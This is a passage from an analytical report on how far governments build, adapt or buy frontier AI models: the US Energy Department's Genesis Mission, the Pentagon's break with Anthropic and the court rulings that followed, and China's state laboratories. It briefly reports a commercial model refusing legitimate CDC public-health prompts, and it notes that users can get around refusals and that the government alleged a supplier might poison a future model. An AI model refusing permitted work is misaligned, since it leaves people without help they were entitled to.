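The department's release review, by contrast, still protects it after the model is released. Laboratory material must pass that review before entering the programme. A model can sometimes reproduce its training data, and nobody can recall open weights, so the department has to assume that anything it gives Arcee could become public. Outside contributors follow a separate procedure, in which they first submit only descriptions of their material. Reviewers then consider its scientific value, the rights attached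 to it, whether experts are available to support it, and whether it is technically compatible with the system, before making a final selection.

### How far GS1 has got

In July, Arcee asked the chosen contributors to deliver pretraining data by 20 August and post-training material by 14 September. The first application deadline then appears to have slipped from 6 to 14 August, the date given in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Arcee is very unlikely to have finished a model that uses those contributions before the autumn.

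Arcee does not seem to have released GS1 as of December 2026, and it is unclear how much of the training the company has completed. It promised an "accelerated schedule" but gave no date. Its earlier Trinity programme took six months to reach its largest model, Trinity Large. If GS1 takes as long, it would appear in early 2027.

The announcement doesn't give the new model's size, training compute or cost. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, about as many as Llama 3.1-405B, but it uses only some of them for each token, so it takes less computation to train on the same amount of text. Arcee is a competent developer, but nothing it has announced suggests that GS1 will equal the best closed models in general ability. GS1 might still be better than those models at repairing an old Fortran simulation, because few other developers will have trained a model on that task with help from people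 who do that work professionally.

The department has good reasons to want open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years so that others can repeat its results. With open weights, it also avoids depending permanently on a supplier's online service. These reasons looked stronger after June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in a day.

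### Which roles the department has taken on

The department's known contribution to GS1 is data and its scientists' time. It is neither the builder nor the host, because its staff don't train the model and Arcee finds the computers. Arcee may not have had all the computing capacity it wanted in July, since the announcement invited infrastructure providers to offer more. The department is a funder only in a loose sense, because the announcement mentions no payment to Arcee.

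Arcee counts as a state-backed builder because it is training a large model with government data. But it had already trained Trinity Large by then, so the project gives an existing builder a new speciality rather than creating a new builder. The project may still matter for Arcee's future, because data and expert help from the national laboratories give a small company an asset that OpenAI can't simply buy, at least until the weights are public.

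The department widened the effort on 7 August with the Genesis Open Models Initiative, whose first model is GS1. Organisations can offer open-weight models if they document how they made the training data and evaluations. They can also supply scientific data and benchmarks, or help make specialised versions of GS1. New rounds are due about every three months. If laboratory staff tune GS1 for their own fields, the department will also become a model adapter.

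Two months earlier, Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, said it had signed a similar agreement, a memorandum of understanding to provide "the foundational AI layer" for all 17 laboratories. Hansen, a reporter for the technology site MeriTalk, based his account on the company's statements, and neither Reflection nor the department answered his questions. It is unclear how Reflection's foundational layer would fit with Arcee's foundation model. Memoranda of understanding often commit the parties to little, and the laboratories may well end up using both models or neither.

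### Models and tools made in the laboratories

Laboratory scientists can train language models themselves. Argonne's AuroraGPT project set out to train models for science on Aurora, the laboratory's own supercomputer. Here the state itself builds the model, using public employees and public computers, and nobody else can withdraw it. But the early versions were small, with about seven billion parameters. Even training one on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B would have taken only about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

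The department increased funding for this kind of work when Genesis began. Its first $320 million in awards, in December 2025, went largely to the national laboratories and included $30 million for Argonne's work on AI models (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). If Argonne spent all $30 million on one training run and nothing on staff, data or experiments, it could buy about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Grok 4's estimated price per operation, somewhat more than was used to train GPT-4.

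In October 2026 the laboratories' joint modelling effort, ModCon, released its first product, which was a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools rather than a model. The package, Genesis Agent Skills, was developed with the American Science Cloud. In an example from ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026), a researcher asks a coding assistant to check whether a body of code is safe, and the package gives the assistant a tested procedure to follow. This could be very useful, perhaps more so to a working scientist than another small language model, but it improves an assistant that somebody else had to build. Argonne also runs a service that gives researchers access to AI models on its high-performance computers, so it is again acting as a host.

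The department is more clearly a funder in the 297 research projects it backed in the mission's first year, few of which concern general-purpose models. The twelve largest awards of October 2026 include a digital replica of a fusion device, an expanded database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department called this sort of work "AI-enabled" in July but was using "Super Intelligence" by October. The new term follows a change in the White House's vocabulary and doesn't indicate that the laboratories have a more capable model.

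### How much money there is

Genesis had no defined budget when Trump launched it, as Scientific American noted, and in February 2026 Gil declined to tell FedScoop what it would cost. Several totals that have circulated since measure different things.

The department received more than 5,000 proposals for its main round of awards and chose 278 in July. Universities led 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. One project on nuclear energy got $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the money. In October the department added twelve large projects worth $159 million and six small ones. According to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which cites Science News, first-year spending on the 297 projects is $434 million and most of the grants last only nine months. On those figures, the July projects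 other than the nuclear one averaged less than $800,000 each, which is enough for a small team to try out an idea but too little to pretrain a large model.

The $5 billion figure that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented to Congress in July is much larger because it covers commitments from about 15 federal agencies. The Defense Department alone said it was on track for over $1.5 billion across two years, according to AIP. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* treats the sum largely as a redirection of research money towards projects that use AI rather than as new money.

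Companies have pledged more than the Energy Department has awarded. In October, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. The pledges go through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February to work with outside partners. The consortium has since grown to about 70 organisations.

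However, a company that values its credits at the price it charges customers can pledge $200 million in computing that costs it much less to provide, and it may win some loyal customers among the scientists who use the credits. Even at face value, $2.4 billion is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest in a day.

Congress has been less generous than the companies. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office, money that was meant for the supercomputers. The Senate's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. When FedScoop reported this in late November, the department was running on a stopgap budget at 2026 levels, due to expire on 11 December. Gil said that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not succeed at the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted it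 as its own.

### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Four days before Trump signed the order creating the mission, the department announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Cho reported that scientists already feared officials would form it from parts of the Office of Science, which has a budget of $8.2 billion and is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. That had not happened by April 2026, when Zhang wrote that the department had announced no plans to move the Office of Science's programmes.

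But the department can shift money without moving any programme to another office. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, most of the funding for the early awards came from the department's regular appropriations or from research funds that the laboratories control. Some of it paid for work that the Office of Science was already funding, so part of Genesis is old work under a new name. Granted AI (2026) goes further and claims that nuclear physics is the first field to pay for the mission, but the source is weak evidence because it is the blog of a company that sells grant software.

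The White House's 2027 budget request gave critics stronger evidence. The White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, including cuts of 9% to nuclear physics and 54% to biological and environmental research. But the request was only a proposal, and the $1.2 billion that the White House wanted for AI and quantum computing would have come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects, not from physics.

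The shift towards AI can affect individual scientists even if no official moved money from one account to another. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme behind one of his grants was ending. He told Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that he later won Genesis money to design genomes with AI. Isaacs called himself fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI for this purpose. A colleague whose research was equally good but had no use for AI would have found it much harder to get Genesis money.

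In November 2026 Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis", according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Figures that his office highlighted for the mission's anniversary give him some support, because they show that its budget is growing. Funding for the Office of Science reached $8.4 billion, and its ten laboratories had a record operating budget of $9.8 billion and a record 28,445 staff, as *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reports.

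It seems likely that Genesis took some money that would otherwise have gone to other research, though the published totals don't settle this or show which projects missed out. The department's awards in the first year came to about $750 million ($320 million in December 2025 and $434 million later), while the Office of Science's budget grew by only about $200 million. The amount taken from other research is probably far smaller than $750 million, because some of the awards run for three years, some of the money came from other offices or from the 2025 budget law, and some went to projects that already existed.

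## Does the Pentagon build its own models or adapt those of companies?

The Pentagon buys frontier models from companies and has the companies adapt them for military use. Some headlines in March 2026 suggested that it had begun to build its own, but there is no public evidence that its staff have trained a large general-purpose model from scratch. It is a customer, though one with unusual powers over its suppliers. (Many of the documents call it the Department of War, a name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order in 2025. Only Congress can change the legal name.)

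### Four contracts and an adapted Claude

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for national-security missions, which the office didn't specify (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Doug Matty, the office's head at the time, described the purchase as "leveraging commercially available solutions".

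The $200 million is a ceiling, and it is much harder to find out what the Pentagon spent. Even the ceiling is less than half the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4's training run. The full $200 million could pay for adapting existing models to military work, but not for building a new frontier model.

The fullest public account of an adapted model comes from a lawsuit. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes how the government used Claude before its dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had worked with Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national-security agencies, in March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use are looser than the commercial version's and allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber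 operations. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when a user asks for something harmful, whereas Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see.

An incident in 2025 shows why agencies want such versions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A public-health agency presumably has good reasons to ask questions about diseases that a company wouldn't want its model to answer for everyone.

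Once Anthropic hands over a copy of the model, it cannot access the copy, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The copy stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. Anthropic therefore relies on the Pentagon's written promise to follow the terms of use. If an officer broke them, Anthropic would have no technical means of stopping the violation and probably wouldn't know about it.

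### A portal for three million people

In December 2025, the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini for Government came first, and officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow soon (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The models on the platform have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. Classified networks have their own suppliers and rules.

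ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive on GenAI.mil. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), but the Pentagon launched both products on 31 August. It intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and it advertised "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom assistants. This is a modest adaptation, and nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI trained a new base model for soldiers.

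Some users are unimpressed with GenAI.mil. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil users could not connect it to an email inbox, call its models from other programs or build agents. Other staff may have been able to build agents, since a Navy photograph from July shows a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors how. These complaints are mostly about the software around the models, so the Pentagon would have the same problem if it trained its own model.

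### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon never added Claude to GenAI.mil. When it discussed doing so with Anthropic in autumn 2025, it told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

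Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon his reasons in a series of emails. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

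The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having any say over lawful military operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system makes it uncertain whether the system will work when the military needs it.

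The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful, and the limits change whenever the law does. Anthropic wanted two limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

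Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both indispensable and a danger to national security.

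Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

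The Pentagon was entitled to refuse a contract whose terms it disliked. It could also argue that refusing wasn't enough, because contractors build Claude into products that the military buys. That argument supports keeping Claude out of military systems, but not Hegseth's order, under which even a company that sells boots to the Army must stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### What Cameron Stanley said about "government-owned environments"

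Later in March, news outlets reported that the Pentagon was building its own AI to replace Claude. The Indian newspaper Mint wrote that it was "working to build its own alternatives" and attributed this to comments that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had made to Bloomberg. Stanley himself claimed less, saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". He added that "engineering work" on them was under way and that he expected the military to be using them "very soon".

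In the first of these remarks, "government-owned" describes the environments, the computer systems on which the models would run. Stanley did not say that the government would own the models or that its staff would train them. The "engineering work" could mean installing a company's model on a secure network, connecting it to military software, testing it or tuning it. These are all tasks for an organization that buys or adapts models rather than building its own.

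His timetable also suggests that the Pentagon was bringing in finished models rather than building its own. Pretraining alone takes even an experienced company weeks or months, so an organisation starting from nothing in March could hardly have expected a replacement for Claude "very soon". Mint reported in the same article that OpenAI and xAI had just made agreements with the Pentagon. Six months later, the military had moved most of its classified work to commercial models.

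Stanley's statement therefore supports the claim that the Pentagon was replacing one supplier with several. Reporting on these programmes has not revealed any large general-purpose model that defence or intelligence staff pretrained themselves. That is only weak evidence against secret work, particularly on a small model. An intelligence agency might well hide the few thousand chips needed to match GPT-4, but the tens of thousands needed to match Grok 4 would be much harder to buy, power and staff without anyone noticing.

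### How a company could train a model on secrets

That same month, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, said the Pentagon was discussing letting companies train their models on classified data, which would take adaptation much further. Companies' models already helped to analyse targets in Iran on classified networks, but they could only read classified material, not learn from it.

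A model can use a secret report in its prompt to write an answer without any change to its weights, so if the software deletes the conversation, the model retains nothing from the report. Training the model on the report changes the weights, which may permanently retain some of the report's content.

The plan had roughly these steps:

1. The Pentagon first tests how well models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.
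2. It accredits a data centre as secure enough for classified work.
3. The company puts a copy of its model in that data centre, so the training doesn't touch the version it sells to everyone else.
4. The company trains the copy on classified data, which might include surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The Pentagon keeps ownership of the data.
5. The company's staff see the data only in rare cases, and only if they hold the right security clearance.

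Ownership of the new weights is less clear, because they would combine the company's model with the government's secrets. The company couldn't take them back to its own systems, and the Pentagon might not have the right to keep using them after the contract ended or to give them to a rival company to improve. A contract could settle this, but the terms are not public.

The training would also make it harder to control who learns what. An ordinary document system can check a reader's clearance every time someone opens a file. A model's weights don't allow such a check for each file, because they mix together the content of thousands of files. Suppose a company trains a model on reports from an informant inside a foreign ministry. An analyst with no clearance for that source might ask an innocent question about the ministry, and the model might give an answer that only the informant could have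 supplied. The analyst might not realise that the answer was secret.

A company can train a model to refuse such questions, but users often find ways around refusals. It is safer to let people use a model only if they have clearance for everything in its training data. The Pentagon would then need either many separate models for different groups of users or a training set that left out much of the material it wanted a model to learn from.

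The account of the plan came from one unnamed official, and it isn't clear whether any company has begun such training. If one does, the resulting model could be better at military analysis than anything on the open market. The Pentagon still wouldn't be building its own model, because the company would supply the base model. Each time the company released a better one, someone would have to repeat the classified training on it.

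### Eight companies for the classified networks

In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to supply its classified networks. According to the technology site TechSpot, these were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, now the company behind Grok. Until the dispute, Anthropic had been the only AI provider in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

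Some of the companies were not there mainly to supply a chatbot. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also provide secure clouds that can run other companies' models, so the Pentagon doesn't have to build new infrastructure. Companies therefore supply much of the hosting as well as the models, regardless of what Stanley meant by "government-owned environments".

Nvidia's agreement is more relevant to a state that wants independence, because the company is supplying its open Nemotron models. Military engineers can modify these without asking permission, and terms of use need not restrict how officers use them. Reflection AI also promises open models, but it hadn't released one when it signed. Neither agreement makes the Pentagon a builder of models, though open models give its staff more room to adapt them.

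Several of the eight companies said that the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which is nearly what Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon replied that such uses would be illegal anyway and urged the companies to trust its oversight. A company's public statement about how a customer will behave is a much weaker assurance than a contract term, and it is hard to know whether the companies have such terms without seeing the contracts.

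### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions the risk must come from | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
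| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March 2026 | Refused to suspend it, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It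 also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's claims, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company.

The Washington judges applied a broader law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not change a model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on the refusals at one agency, apparently the CDC, and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

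Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The CDC had been using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a software supplier, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. However, the Washington court asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. Under that standard, a model's past refusal of an agency's requests is some evidence that it might refuse again.

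The judges' readings of the two laws are compatible, but their accounts of the government's motive are hard to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for criticism, while the Washington majority concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The timing supports the majority, because the designation followed directly from the missed deadline. But Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had increased the risk, which suggests that the company's public statements played some part.

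The Washington ruling could affect every other supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought Anthropic could influence Claude because it had trained the model and could supply updates. OpenAI could influence ChatGPT, and Google could influence Gemini, in the same way. If the Pentagon applied this concern to all its suppliers, it would want a model it had trained itself. So far it has accepted suppliers that agree to its terms.

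On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the California injunction stops it from forcing contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

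### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon moved away from Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the military data system run by Palantir, had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had reason to present the replacements favorably because he had led the break with Anthropic.

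He was more persuasive in arguing that the underlying mistake was being "solely reliant on one model". Even without a dispute, he said, the Pentagon would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind. With several suppliers, it can switch when another company's model becomes the best. It can also negotiate from a stronger position, because no single company can insist on terms that the others don't ask for.

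The break was less complete than the language on both sides suggested. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports cited in the California court's order indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it was so good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. An agency that badly wants the best model for a task may be willing to buy it from a company its own department calls a risk.

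On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two that Lin found had divided the parties in February, and he may have been referring to older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

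The Pentagon replaced most uses of a deeply embedded model in about six months because other American companies had comparable models ready to sell. A state that depends on one main domestic supplier, as France's defence ministry may with Mistral, could not punish that supplier as easily.

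## How much of China's frontier AI is the state's work?

Private companies make China's strongest AI models, and state laboratories now largely build on those models. No public institution has matched the recent record of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Alibaba or Xiaomi. These companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so the Chinese government can install a leading domestic model without a contract or the developer's permission, an option the Pentagon mostly lacks.

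### What the state laboratories have made

The Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to be the most active of the state laboratories in large models. The city government founded it in 2020 with two universities and the AI company SenseTime, according to the *PJLab* entry in LabIndex, an anonymous online directory. LabIndex lists an annual budget of 5–8 billion yuan ($700 million to $1.1 billion) and more than 30,000 AI chips, but gives no source for either figure. If the budget figure is roughly right, the laboratory's whole budget is about a tenth of what Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research computing alone in 2025.

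The laboratory's recent models nearly all descend from a company's:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | August 2025 | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, smaller version | 2026 | 35 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Atria Dawn Preview | September 2026 | 744 billion | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |

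*Intern-S1* (2025) describes how the laboratory made the first of these. The developers started with Qwen3, added components for reading images and measurements such as seismic waves, and continued pretraining on five trillion tokens, over half of them scientific. They then post-trained the model on more than a thousand kinds of task.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the model's developers quadrupled its size without starting again. A model of this type divides much of its network into "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The developers copied the existing experts to make a much larger pool, split the pool into eight groups, and had the router choose one expert from each group. Each group has its own chips, so this keeps some chips from sitting idle while others are overloaded. The method worked only if every group received copies of the experts that the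 old model had used most. In a trial on a smaller model, distributing the copies differently lowered performance by more than 20 points.

This is skilled engineering, but the pretraining didn't take much computing power. Training 22 billion active parameters on six trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand B200 chips could supply in ten days. Alibaba had already done most of the compute-intensive early training.

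By the developers' own figures, Intern-S1-Pro was close to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in general ability. It scored 86.6 to Kimi's 87.1 on a broad knowledge test, and was clearly worse at programming (74.3 to 85.0) but slightly better at following instructions. On some scientific tests it beat American models by huge margins, including 52.5 to 10.2 against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on biological sequences. But the developers had trained it on the dataset that goes with that test, and OpenAI probably hadn't trained GPT-5.2 on it. I read the score as evidence that the laboratory can specialise a model well, but not that it has overtaken OpenAI in biology.

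Intern-S1-Pro's successor suggests that size wasn't the main reason for the earlier model's performance. *Intern-S2-Preview*, the laboratory's model card, reports that the 35-billion-parameter version performs about as well as Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks with a thirtieth of the parameters. InternLM credits harder and more varied scientific training, though a newer Alibaba base model presumably helped too. A larger version has 397 billion parameters (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026).

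In October 2026 the laboratory said that mathematicians had used Intern-S2 to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a problem about chaotic systems that had been open for about 30 years. *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the model searched the literature and tried many lines of proof in parallel, while the researchers chose which to pursue. Two teams at Peking University checked the proof formally. The article doesn't make clear how much of the proof the mathematicians could have found without the model.

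Atria Dawn comes closest to the companies' best models. It came first on five of 16 tests and second on three, according to Zhao's article in a Chinese science newspaper, *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026). The scores below, from *Atria Dawn* (2026), are again the developers' own.

| Test | Atria Dawn | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Best of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | Best of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 |
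|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (software flaws) | 86.5 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| BFCL v4 (using outside tools) | 77.0 | 74.1 | 71.4 | No score |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 92.5 | No score | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| MLE-bench Lite (machine-learning contests) | 86.2 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.9 |

The comparison with GLM-5.3 is the most useful because GLM-5.3 is Zhipu's own later version of GLM-5.2, the model the laboratory started from. On these tests, the laboratory's post-training improved GLM-5.2 slightly more than Zhipu did. The laboratory could do this only because Zhipu had already pretrained a very good model and published the weights. With Atria Dawn, the Chinese state is therefore an adapter, and an unusually capable one because its own laboratory does the adapting. The laboratory pretrained smaller models in earlier years, so it may be able to build a large one from scratch, but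 it has had little reason to.

The other state laboratories are further from this contest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that the city and the science ministry helped set up in 2018, released a model in October 2025 that generates images as well as text. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports high scores for following instructions about pictures and for putting legible writing in them, but these can't be compared with Kimi's scores for programming or DeepSeek's for research. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a public institution in Shenzhen, helped Huawei train a 200-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 Huawei chips in 2021. The laboratory seems to have been much less prominent in language models since.

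The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main public research organisation, released version 2.0 of its Panshi science model in July 2026. *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0持续探索科学智能新范式* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports that the model's developers prepared eight million examples of scientific reasoning and that more than 30 universities, research institutes and state companies use it. The announcement included no parameter count or test scores, so it's impossible to say how good the model is.

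State-linked developers elsewhere have made similar choices. Nex-AGI, a project started by a public research institute in Shanghai, built its largest model on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter base, and the state-owned China Telecom released a language model with only 29 billion parameters. Anyone can download all of these models from the National Supercomputing Internet, a state platform, as Zhao describes.

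### What the state gives the companies

MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes Beijing's approach to language models as "whole-of-nation". Much of the state support comes from local governments, and Shanghai's is fairly well documented.

Shanghai offers AI subsidies worth a billion yuan ($139 million), according to AI News. Of this, 600 million yuan is for computing, 300 million for discounts on AI models and 100 million for training data, and the city pays between 10% and 100% of a contract. (The headline of Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* gives a total ten times as high, possibly because of a currency conversion error.) The computing subsidy is about $83 million, a sixth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, and many firms have to share it. At the Shanghai Supercomputing Center, a firm can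 claim up to 300,000 yuan (about $41,000) a year for using the public AI platform (SHINE's *Shanghai accelerates AI ecosystem development, beefing up self-reliance amid global challenges*). That would hardly matter to a company training a frontier model, though it would help one that wants to use a model.

The state also buys shares, often through "guidance funds", which invest public money in industries that officials want to promote. CDO Magazine's *Shanghai Launches CNY 2 Bn AI Investment Funds* (2025) reports that Shanghai launched two funds in January 2025, with a billion yuan for language models and another billion for robots and similar machines. The city later added a 3 billion yuan fund for models, data and computing. Longport's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* reports that the city's state investors backed several AI firms while private money was scarce, before the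 firms went public. Zhipu took money from state-owned investors in several other cities in 2025.

Public bodies also build computing centres. A state-backed operator in Shanghai's Songjiang district runs one of the country's first clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Zhuang's *Inside Shanghai's "10,000-GPU clusters"*. The city wants 200,000 petaFLOPS of computing power by 2027. If it measures this at 16-bit precision, the target equals about 89,000 B200 chips. That would be enough in principle to train Grok 4 in under three months, but the capacity is spread over many centres and users. Shanghai Instrument & Electronics, a local industrial group, leads a construction programme with Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese chipmakers, according to City News Service. The national government chose eight regions as computing hubs in 2022, partly to move data centres to places with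 cheap electricity.

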